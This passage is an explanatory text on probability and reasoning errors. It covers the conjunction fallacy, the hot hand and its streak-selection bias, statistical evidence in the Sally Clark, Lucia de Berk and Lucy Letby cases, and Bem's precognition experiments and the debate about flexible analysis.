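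Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of exchanging more critiques. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, call this adversarial collaboration. In the procedure they recommend, the opponents say beforehand which results would change their minds, and the arbiter, who also controls the data, records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. The three researchers thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

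Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as two separate groups. He predicted that the error would disappear with this wording, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Each participant judged only one phrase. The table shows the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each phrase. The last column comes from a later replication.

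| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's prediction. Participants had also estimated the number of high school teachers, and Hertwig suspected that this extra item had affected their answers. The second experiment left it out, and participants gave almost the same figure for Hertwig's phrase as for "bank tellers" alone. Kahneman then suggested that people rely more on resemblance when they compare several descriptions. The third experiment added five other items to rank, and the error reappeared with both phrases. The two men still disagreed about what the results meant.

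*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. Like the experiment that had favoured Hertwig, the replication used no extra items. This time the estimates for both phrases were roughly double the estimate for bank tellers, with no meaningful difference between the two. Because the sample was much larger than in the 2001 experiments, this is good evidence that the ambiguity of "and" does not cause the error.

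The replication gave less support to the idea that the error is general. The participants also read about James, a rebellious artist's son, and estimated how many of 100 men like him were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. Their estimates for the combination were slightly lower, as the rule requires. This may be because the sketch of James was less suggestive. Participants thought 58 of 100 women like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James would be artists. Earlier research had found the error more common when one part of the description seems very likely and the other very unlikely.

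### Which standard makes an answer wrong?

Even if participants understood the question, they made an error only if the conjunction rule is the right standard. In 1981 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational, because the rules of good reasoning ultimately rest on people's own considered intuitions. On his account, when most people break a rule in an experiment, the explanation is a passing slip, a lack of education or a rule that does not fit the problem.

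The argument has some force for base rates, because people can reasonably disagree about which population is relevant. It is weaker for the conjunction rule, which people generally accept when it is stated abstractly. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that the rule holds in several unorthodox theories of probability, including one of Cohen's.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, made a more specific objection. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in the long run. For a strict frequentist, asking for the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller makes no sense, so no answer can violate probability theory. Gigerenzer accepts that the usual answer does violate theories that treat probability as a degree of belief, including Bayesian ones.

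This does not justify the bets people placed on "feminist bank teller." Even without a theory of probability, "bank teller" is clearly the better bet, because it wins whenever "feminist bank teller" wins and may also win when "feminist bank teller" loses.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids the objection altogether, because it used a die, which anyone can roll as often as they like. The die had four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up on successive rolls. The choices included

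red, green, red, red, red

and

green, red, green, red, red, red.

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so it can never come up without the shorter one. But it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students playing for real money chose it. The problem did not use the words "probable" or "and".

Gigerenzer also argued that comparing separate groups cannot show a fallacy, because no single person has given inconsistent answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that, by the same reasoning, a trial could not show that one drug works better than another unless someone had taken both. The analogy is fair if the question is whether resemblance distorts estimates. But Gigerenzer was right that a difference between groups doesn't show that any particular person was irrational.

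Tversky and Kahneman's standard for a fallacy was closer to Cohen's than their dispute might suggest. They called an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a mistake and should have known better. The doctors' answers meet this standard, as most of those who discussed them were surprised and dismayed. In the dice problem, 76 per cent of a new group chose the correct argument when shown both arguments. The Linda problem is a harder case, because some students still preferred the argument from resemblance after reading the explanation.

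### Small samples, gamblers and flight instructors

Judgement by resemblance also affects what people expect of chance. In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman reported that even professional psychologists expect a small random sample to closely resemble the population it comes from. They called this belief in the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers, which says that large samples tend to resemble the population. According to *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"* (Syed, 2023), the original article gave few details of its method, and apparently nobody had replicated it by 2023, when Hong and Feldman planned to do so.

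One of the questions concerned children from a population with an average IQ of 100. A researcher tests a random sample of 50, and the first child scores 150. What average should the researcher expect for the whole sample? The other 49 children should average 100, so the answer is

(150 + 49 × 100)/50 = 101.

Many people say 100, as if the remaining children would make up for the first. The gambler's fallacy is the same mistake. After a run of reds at roulette, gamblers feel that black is due. But each spin is independent, so later results dilute a run without cancelling it. If a fair coin's first ten tosses are all heads, the expected share of heads after 1,000 tosses is 50.5%, since half of the other 990 should be heads.

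Dilution also helps explain regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by one nearer the average. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described flight instructors who praised trainees for very smooth landings and criticised them harshly for very rough ones. The next landing was usually worse after praise and better after criticism. The instructors concluded that praise harms performance and criticism improves it.

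The instructors would have got the same impression from praising high throws of a pair of dice and criticising low ones. After a total of 11, the next throw is lower 33 times out of 36, and after a total of 3, it is higher 33 times out of 36. A landing depends on skill as well as luck, but an unusually good one probably involved some good luck, and the trainee is unlikely to be as lucky next time. The instructors could have tested their theory by tossing a coin to decide whether to praise, criticise or say nothing, then comparing the next landings of trainees whose previous landings were equally good.

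### The basketball study

Almost all basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in 1985. Their main experiment used 26 players from the men's and women's teams at Cornell University. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance where they should make about half.

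The players made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row, and 45 per cent after three or more misses. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Gilovich and colleagues concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people expect chance to alternate more than it does, so an ordinary run of hits looks too long to be luck. Professional players and coaches rejected the finding, which made it a more striking example of irrational belief. In 2011 Kahneman was still calling the hot hand a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion".

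### Three flips of a coin

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo found a mistake in the comparison. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and, after each head, writes down the result of the next flip. On average, what share of the recorded results should be heads? There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
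| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none to count |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none to count |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average share in the six sequences that have one is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12,

or about 42 per cent. Most people, including many trained in statistics, expect 50.

Across all eight sequences, eight flips follow a head and four of them are heads, as expected from a fair coin. But HHH contains two of those four heads and counts only once in the average, the same as HTT, where only one flip follows a head. Averaging the sequences therefore gives too little weight to the ones in which heads follow heads.

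Miller and Sanjurjo use Bayes' rule to prove that this happens in any sequence of at least three flips. A result picked at random from the written list is a tail more often than a head, because when a flip comes up heads, the flip after it also goes on the list, and each result on a longer list is less likely to be picked.

The bias is larger for longer streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads after five heads in a row averages only 35 per cent. A gambler could also lose money because of it. Suppose a $5 ticket pays $10 if, in four flips, more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. Ties, and sequences in which no flip follows a head, are played again. The ticket's expected value is only $4, although the bet looks fair.

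The bias may help to explain the gambler's fallacy. Someone who watches many short sequences, and remembers the share of heads after heads in each but not the number of flips, will conclude that tails tend to follow heads.

### What the corrected data show

The same bias lowers a player's apparent success rate after a run of hits and raises it after a run of misses. For a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand, the expected rate is 8 percentage points lower after a run of hits than after a run of misses. The Cornell players' rate was 4 points higher after hits, which is 12 points above the difference expected by chance.

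Adjusting for each player's success rate and number of shots, Miller and Sanjurjo estimated the effect at 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 22. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 percentage points above the median one in the 2015–16 season. The corrected difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players they could assess and statistically significant for five, when chance alone should produce one or two significant results.

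Miller and Sanjurjo checked this by rearranging each player's hits and misses in every possible order and comparing the real sequence with the rearranged ones. This method needs no correction, because the rearranged sequences contain the same bias, and it gave similar results. They then collected or corrected the results of other shooting studies.

| Study | Shots per player | Corrected effect, percentage points |
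| --- | --- | --- |
| Cornell players, 1985 | 100 for most | 13 |
| Olympic players, 2013 | 40 | 18 |
| NBA three-point contests | 100 or more | 8 |
| Jagacinski and colleagues, 1979 | 540 | 7 |
| Miller and Sanjurjo, 2014 | 900 or more | 4 |

The figure of 18 is the least secure, because it comes almost entirely from the correction. The Olympic players did 2 points worse after hits, and the expected bias with only 40 shots is 20 points. The two studies with the most shots per player needed much less correction and gave the smallest effects. But all five figures may understate what happens when a player is hot. Three hits in a row are often just luck, so the shots after them include many by players in their normal form.

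### Do fans still exaggerate?

Belief in the hot hand is therefore not an illusion, but people may still believe in it too strongly. Gilovich and colleagues had also asked the Cornell players to bet on each other's shots, and concluded that the players could not predict them. But they had tested each bettor separately, with too little data to detect a modest ability. Miller and Sanjurjo combined the bets and found that the shooters' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit.

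In another study, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improves after three hits in a row. The rankings agreed well with the teammates' results in a shooting experiment that the rankers had not watched (a correlation of 0.60 in the expected direction), so some people evidently know who gets hot. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches probably sometimes see a hot hand when there is none, or respond too strongly to a real one, but they find no clear evidence that people generally exaggerate it.

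Games are harder to judge than shooting experiments, because opponents guard a player more closely when that player keeps scoring. In the professional games that Gilovich and colleagues studied, players made a smaller share of their shots after a run of hits. Later researchers found that this drop disappears when they allow even partly for the defence and the position of the shot. A fan may therefore be right that a player is shooting better than usual and still be wrong to think the next shot is more likely to go in.

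## Sally Clark, Lucia de Berk and Lucy Letby: statistics in murder trials

Given enough families and hospitals, some clusters of deaths will occur by chance. In three well-known murder cases, suspicion began because people felt that so many deaths could not be a coincidence. Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons. Lucia de Berk in the Netherlands and Lucy Letby in England were nurses who were on duty when patients unexpectedly died or collapsed. All three were convicted of murder. Appeal courts later cleared Clark and De Berk, while Letby's convictions still stood on 6 December 2026.

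### One in 73 million

Clark's son Christopher died at 11 weeks in December 1996, and his brother Harry at 8 weeks in January 1998. The Court of Appeal's judgment explaining why she was freed, *Clark, R v* (2003), sets out the evidence from her 1999 trial. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury how unlikely it was that both boys had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, the unexplained death of a baby.

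Meadow used a government-funded study that gave the rate of SIDS for families with various risk factors. The Clarks did not smoke, had a wage and did not have a young mother, and for such families the rate was 1 in 8,543. For two deaths, he multiplied this figure by itself:

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million.

He said this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years, and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

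Squaring the figure is correct only if one SIDS death in a family leaves the risk to the next child unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid, because brothers and sisters share genes and a home, and either may put them at risk. Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, estimated that siblings of children who died of SIDS are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die of it, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. Starting from the average risk of 1 in 1,303, that makes the risk to a second child roughly 1 in 100, and the chance of two deaths

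1/1,303 × 1/100 ≈ 1/130,000.

This is about 560 times Meadow's figure, partly because Hill started from the average family and Meadow from a low-risk one. It is uncertain how much a first death raises the risk of a second. Australia's Folbigg Inquiry, which examined another mother's convictions, cites Hill for a lower range of 5 to 10 times. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a later British study that found nearly 4 sudden unexpected deaths per 1,000 births in families that had already had one. That is more than 10 times the national rate, but the study included deaths with a known cause, and a few were homicides. All these estimates are far from independence, under which a first death would not raise the risk of a second.

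### The prosecutor's fallacy

Some newspapers reported a 1 in 73 million chance that the Clark deaths were innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy of confusing the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. The doctors who mistook a mammogram's detection rate for the chance of cancer made a similar error.

The error is easiest to see with DNA. In *Doheny and Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal considered a DNA profile that one person in a million shares. Among about 26 million men in the United Kingdom, roughly 26 would have it. If nothing else links a matching defendant to the crime, the chance that he left the sample is about 1 in 26. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the chance of his innocence at one in a million.

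In Clark's case, the jury knew that two babies had died, which is very rare whatever the cause. The useful question was which explanation was more likely. In his expert statement on the case, *Sally Clark Appeal*, the statistician Philip Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered before their first birthday. Squaring 14/649,489 gives about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders, so the reasoning used to rule out SIDS would rule out murder even more strongly. Dawid did not offer this as a real estimate, since a parent who has killed one child may well be more likely to kill another.

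Better estimates come from families in which two babies died. The epidemiologist Robert Carpenter and colleagues followed families in a support programme for parents who had lost a baby. They identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double homicides, according to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. The prior odds on murder are then 2 to 18, or 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. Hill's estimate was almost the same, with SIDS about 10 times as likely as murder.

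The medical evidence then changes these odds. Dawid supposed, purely as an illustration, that it was five times as probable if the boys had been murdered as if they had died of SIDS. With Carpenter's prior odds, that gives

1/9 × 5 = 5/9,

or a 36 per cent chance of murder. To reach 99 per cent, the medical evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 891.

Both the prior odds and the choice of hypotheses are open to dispute. Carpenter's team had to decide which deaths were natural, and any murders they counted as SIDS would make the odds on murder too low. *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, a critique of the statisticians, also objects that the argument in court was not simply between two SIDS deaths and two murders. Several doctors, including some called by the prosecution, would have recorded the causes of death as unascertained. One boy might also have died from an illness the pathologist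 had missed.

### What freed Sally Clark

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure of 1 in 73 million did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but thought the rest of the case against her overwhelming. They did not know that a laboratory had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several samples from Harry, including the fluid around his brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had received the results before the trial and told neither side's lawyers.

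These results were the main reason the court quashed the convictions in January 2003. An expert in infant deaths testified that Harry had probably died of the infection, and the judges decided that this evidence might have changed the jury's mind. If Harry's death might have been natural, the conviction for Christopher's murder was unsafe too. The court heard little argument about the statistics, but said they would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if they had been fully argued. The trial judge had warned jurors not to convict on statistics, but the Court of Appeal suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect on them.

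The judges thought Williams had acted in good faith. They described his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". He had first attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection, and changed his mind only after Harry died.

The prosecution had also listed seven similarities between the deaths. For example, both babies were about the same age and were found at about half past nine in the evening. Clark's husband was out when Christopher died and was due to go away the day after Harry died. The court found that five of the seven had little or no value, and remarked that there will always be some loose similarities in family life. Picking out similarities after the event is a form of the sharpshooter fallacy.

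### One in 342 million

In September 2001, a baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague while Lucia de Berk was on duty. Colleagues were already suspicious of her. The hospital searched its records for suspicious deaths and resuscitations, and so did the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked on two wards. The statistician Henk Elffers used the resulting counts to advise the court.

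| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Chance of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juliana | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that incidents fall on shifts at random. For the Juliana ward, the chance that all eight would fall in De Berk's shifts is

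142/1,029 × 141/1,028 × ... × 135/1,022,

with eight fractions in all. He multiplied the result by 27, because any of the ward's 27 nurses might have had such a run, which gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the figures for the three wards together:

1/335,000 × 1/73 × 1/14 ≈ 1/342 million.

The last step is wrong, because a product of p-values is not a p-value. A nurse who worked in 20 hospitals and had an ordinary p-value of 0.5 in each would get a product of about one in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives about 1 in 1.6 million on these figures.

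That is still a tiny probability, but the counts were unreliable. The hospital had no fixed definition of a suspicious incident, and De Berk's presence could make an event look suspicious. The philosopher Ton Derksen, who campaigned for a retrial, pointed out that fewer children died on the Juliana ward in the three years she worked there (six) than in the three years before (seven).

The Juliana incidents had also raised the initial suspicion, so they could not serve as an independent test of it. Elffers's factor of 27 allowed for the choice of nurse but not for this double use of the data. Ronald Meester and colleagues made this objection in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse Lucia de B.* (2006). Without the Juliana ward, 6 of the 19 incidents occurred during De Berk's shifts, and the probability of six or more by chance alone is about 1 in 50. Even these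 counts came from a search that began after she had become a suspect.

Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong questioned the assumption that every nurse has the same risk of witnessing an incident, because some work more nights or look after sicker patients. When they allowed the rate to vary widely between nurses, the probability for all three wards together was also about 1 in 50. They had to assume how much nurses vary, so this figure is not definitive, but it shows that an assumption nobody had checked could change the result by a factor of millions.

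A court sentenced De Berk to life in prison in 2003. In 2004 the appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders and upheld the sentence. It said it had not relied on the probability calculation. It treated two poisonings as proved by medical evidence and then accepted weaker evidence for the other cases. Later experts concluded that the baby who died in September 2001 had probably not been poisoned. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and on 14 April 2010 the appeal court in Arnhem acquitted De Berk of all the murders and attempted murders.

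### The shift chart in the Letby case

Lucy Letby worked in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the number of deaths rose in 2015 and 2016. Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The prosecution showed jurors a chart of 25 suspicious events, with crosses marking which of the unit's 38 nurses were on duty for each. Only Letby had a cross for every event. The prosecution did not give a probability for this, like the figure of 1 in 342 million in Lucia de Berk's case.

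If a chart shows that a nurse was on duty at every suspicious event, how much that means depends on how investigators chose the events. Suppose a nurse works 40 per cent of the shifts, and 60 babies collapse without an obvious explanation. About 24 will collapse during her shifts by chance, and if investigators list only those, the chart will show her at all 24. But if doctors picked out 25 suspicious collapses without regard to who was working, the probability that all of them would fall in her shifts by chance is 0.4^25, or about 1 in 9 billion.

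Dewi Evans, the prosecution's lead medical expert, said he had identified suspicious events from the medical notes before he knew about Letby. Critics reply that the hospital's consultants already suspected her when they went to the police. Parallel Parliament's *Lucy Letby Case* (2026) records a Commons debate in March 2026 in which an MP criticised the police for focusing on her after a single meeting with two of those consultants. The final chart also covered only events in the charges, and the prosecution could hardly charge Letby with attacks that took place when she was absent, so her column was bound to be full. The chart did show that no other nurse was present every time, but this matters only if the events were crimes and one person committed them all.

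The prosecution argued that medical evidence showed the babies' deaths and collapses were crimes. Its experts said that Letby had injected air into babies' veins or stomachs, overfed some with milk and poisoned two with insulin. Blood tests on those two showed high insulin but little C-peptide, which the body releases along with its own insulin. At the trial, Letby accepted that someone had given them insulin but denied that it was her. Jurors also heard from colleagues and saw notes she had written, including "I am evil I did this", though in other notes she protested her innocence. Although the chart showed Letby on duty at every event, in 2023 the jury acquitted her on two counts and could not agree on six.

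The prosecution experts used a 1989 paper on air in babies' blood vessels, co-written by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee. Lee argued that they had misread its account of skin discolouration. The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024, saying no expert had diagnosed injected air from skin colour alone. In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists led by Lee said it had found no medical evidence of murder, and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. Other specialists have questioned whether the insulin test was reliable enough for a criminal trial.

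The chart proves little if there were no attacks, so the panel's conclusions are a serious challenge, but no court has yet tested them by cross-examination. Letby's trial lawyers called no medical expert, so the jury heard only the prosecution's experts on the causes of the collapses. The same MP argued that the police had ignored poor hygiene and 12 stillbirths at the hospital in the same period. These might point to a wider problem with care, although a run of stillbirths can happen by chance. Policing minister Sarah Jones defended the investigation as meticulous and pointed to the jury trial and two appeal processes, according to Police Professional's *Cheshire Constabulary refutes claims of ‘egregious’ failures in Letby case*.

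### The legal position on 6 December 2026

Letby remains in prison, serving 15 whole-life terms. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which looks for miscarriages of justice, has been reviewing her convictions since she applied in February 2025. Its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) explains that the commission can send the case back to the Court of Appeal if new evidence or argument creates a "real possibility" that the court would overturn a conviction. The commission does not decide whether she is guilty. Her barrister says it has received 31 reports by 26 experts.

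On 17 July 2026 the commission told the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the original inquiry, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August. This became public in early December. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence in court. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers had asked for an urgent review in November because of concerns about Peter Hindmarsh, another prosecution expert.

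Other official decisions have not settled the dispute. In January 2026, prosecutors declined to charge Letby over further deaths and collapses, and an independent prosecutor later upheld that decision. This means only that the evidence did not justify those charges. In September, a public inquiry criticised a "complete failure at all levels" to protect babies at the hospital, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry examined the hospital's response and did not retry the case.

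### Investigating without knowing the suspect

In September 2022, weeks before Letby's first trial began, the Royal Statistical Society published *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report on suspected murders by medical staff. It recommends that investigators consult statisticians early and consider other explanations for a rise in deaths, such as sicker patients or changes in staffing. It also advises investigators to define a suspicious event in advance, apply the definition to every case in the period, and ensure that the people who classify the events don't know whether the suspect was on duty.

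This is blinding, as in a medical trial, and some evidence suggests that it matters in forensic work. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts the data from a DNA mixture in a real rape case, without the background. Two analysts who knew about the case had earlier concluded that a suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the result inconclusive. The comparison involves one sample and two original analysts, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

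In Clark's case the Court of Appeal firmly rejected the suggestion that pathologists should examine a body without hearing the possible explanations for the death. The examination alters the body, so by the time a pathologist learns of an explanation, the evidence for or against it may be gone. This is a good argument for telling the pathologist how the baby was found, but it does not apply to a doctor reviewing old hospital notes, who can classify the collapses before seeing the staff rota.

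### Bayes' rule before juries

Forensic scientists can avoid the prosecutor's fallacy by giving a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under the prosecution's account with how probable it is under the defence's. The court then uses all the evidence to decide how likely guilt is. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends this approach.

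English courts have accepted some of this reasoning and refused the rest. Under *Doheny and Adams*, a DNA expert may say how common a profile is and how many people in the country probably share it, but not how likely it is that the defendant left the sample. Stating the number of people who share a profile is close to using the natural frequencies that help people interpret medical tests.

A DNA match was the only prosecution evidence against Denis Adams, who was accused of rape. The victim had not picked him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The statistician Peter Donnelly, for the defence, showed jurors how to put a number on each piece of evidence and combine the numbers using Bayes' rule. The jury convicted Adams, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 1996, partly because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use the rule.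 A second jury also heard about Bayes' rule and convicted him again. The court dismissed his second appeal in 1997 and said the method drew jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity".

The judges had reason to worry, since most people struggle with Bayes' rule even when they are given all the numbers, and these jurors had to come up with several themselves. But jurors who are told that a match is a one in 200 million coincidence, as the prosecution said in this case, also need some way to weigh it against an alibi, and people relying on common sense tend to leave the alibi out.

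In *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving a shoe print, the court went further and ruled that footwear experts should not calculate likelihood ratios, because nobody had reliable figures for how common each type of shoe was. It accepted such calculations for DNA, and possibly for other fields with a firm statistical basis. Many forensic scientists objected that an expert who says a print gives "moderate support" to the prosecution is still judging how common the shoe is, and that the defence has less to challenge without figures.

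## The 2011 precognition experiments: flexible analysis and preregistration

Investigators who already suspect a nurse may, without meaning to, count only the incidents that fit their suspicion. Scientists run a similar risk when they see an experiment's data before deciding how to analyse it. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, used the ordinary methods of psychology and reported evidence that people can sense the future. Many psychologists concluded that something was wrong with the methods. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) list Bem's article first among the events that led psychologists to reform their field. Preregistration became one of the main reforms.

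### Nine experiments

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most reversed the order of events in a familiar psychological effect, so that people responded before the thing that was supposed to influence them. In the first, 100 students each made 36 guesses about which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess, so the students should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 828 of 1,560 guesses, or 53.1 per cent, instead of the expected 780 (p = 0.01). With other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time.

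In the eighth experiment, students saw 48 words and typed as many as they could remember. The computer then picked 24 of the words at random, and the students practised those. They had already remembered slightly more of these words than of the other 24. The ninth experiment added another practice exercise and found a larger effect among 50 students.

Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Bem used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With two-sided tests, seven would have been significant. The combined p-value for all nine was about 1 in 75 billion, but the average effect was small, at 0.22 standard deviations.

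### The replications

*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three preregistered attempts to repeat the memory experiment, with 150 people in all. None succeeded, and the combined p-value was 0.83. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, the entry for Bem's article in an online atlas of replications, lists eight replications, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Supporters could point to a meta-analysis by Bem and others that combined 14 studies of the curtain experiment and found a positive effect overall.

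Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to design a test that both sides would accept. A panel of 29 experts, including Bem, agreed on the method beforehand. Fifteen of them thought Bem's results showed extrasensory perception and 14 did not. Ten laboratories then tested 2,115 people, more than twice as many as in the 14 earlier studies combined. Participants were right in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 guesses with erotic pictures.

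A later project shows that a chance pattern can survive one repetition. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran the curtain experiment three more times, with 26,483 people. In the first study, people were right 49.48 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Nobody had predicted this, so the researchers made it the hypothesis of a second study, with 127,000 guesses. People were right 49.65 per cent of the time, again significantly below chance (p = 0.013). In a third study, with 217,800 guesses, the figure was 50.07 per cent and the effect disappeared. Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was probably a false positive or an error of method.

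### How strong must the evidence be?

In 2011, before the replications, psychologists had to decide what to make of Bem's own data. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that precognition is so improbable that it needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary claim. It has no known mechanism, and casinos' profits suggest that gamblers cannot foresee results. They calculated that a roulette player who could foresee the colour 53.1 per cent of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching €1 million before going broke.

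To illustrate the argument, they gave precognition a prior probability of 10^−20 and imagined a flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 in its favour. At such small probabilities, the odds and the probability are practically equal, so Bayes' rule gives

10^−20 × 19 = 1.9 × 10^−19.

The experiment makes precognition 19 times as probable as before, and it remains wildly improbable.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also argued that Bem's data were weaker evidence for precognition than the p-values suggested. They calculated likelihood ratios for ten of Bem's tests, comparing precognition with chance. Only one test favoured precognition by a factor of more than 3, while three favoured chance by more than 3. The other six gave only weak evidence either way.

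Such a calculation depends on how large the effect is assumed to be if precognition exists. Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objected that their critics had assumed unrealistically large effects. The critics had assigned a 57 per cent probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, while effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3. A hypothesis that mostly predicts large effects fits the data poorly when the observed effect is small, even if that small effect is real. When Bem and colleagues assumed smaller effects, the nine experiments together favoured precognition over chance by a factor of 13,669.

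They were right about the size of the effects, since nobody who believes in precognition expects it to be strong. But their ratio compares precognition only with chance, on the assumption that Bem's experiments and analyses were sound. Suppose a reader gives a prior probability of one in a million to precognition and one in 100 to a hidden flaw that would produce the same results. The data are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the flaw remains 10,000 times as likely as precognition, however badly chance explains the data. Bem wrote in the original article that a sceptic might logically suspect a hidden flaw in a complicated experiment, and gave this as a reason for keeping the experiments simple.

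### Four flexible choices

In a guide to writing articles, Bem had advised psychologists to examine their data from every angle and "Go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed that this is a good way to find hypotheses, but researchers cannot then use the same data to test them. They saw signs of fishing in Bem's 2011 article. The first experiment used several kinds of pictures, any of which might have given the significant result. The fifth reported women's results separately from men's, though Bem wrote that earlier research had found no consistent difference between the sexes.

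Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that such flexibility can produce a statistically significant result even for an impossible effect, such as a song changing a listener's age. In a real experiment, 20 students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they reported that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

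That account was true but incomplete. The experimenters had tested 34 students and dropped a third group, who heard a children's song. They had checked the results after about every ten students, without deciding beforehand when to stop. They had also asked the students about many other things, including the square root of 100 and Canadian quarterbacks, so they could choose which answers to adjust for. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

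They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed, each starting with 20 people per group. The table shows how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher could choose | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
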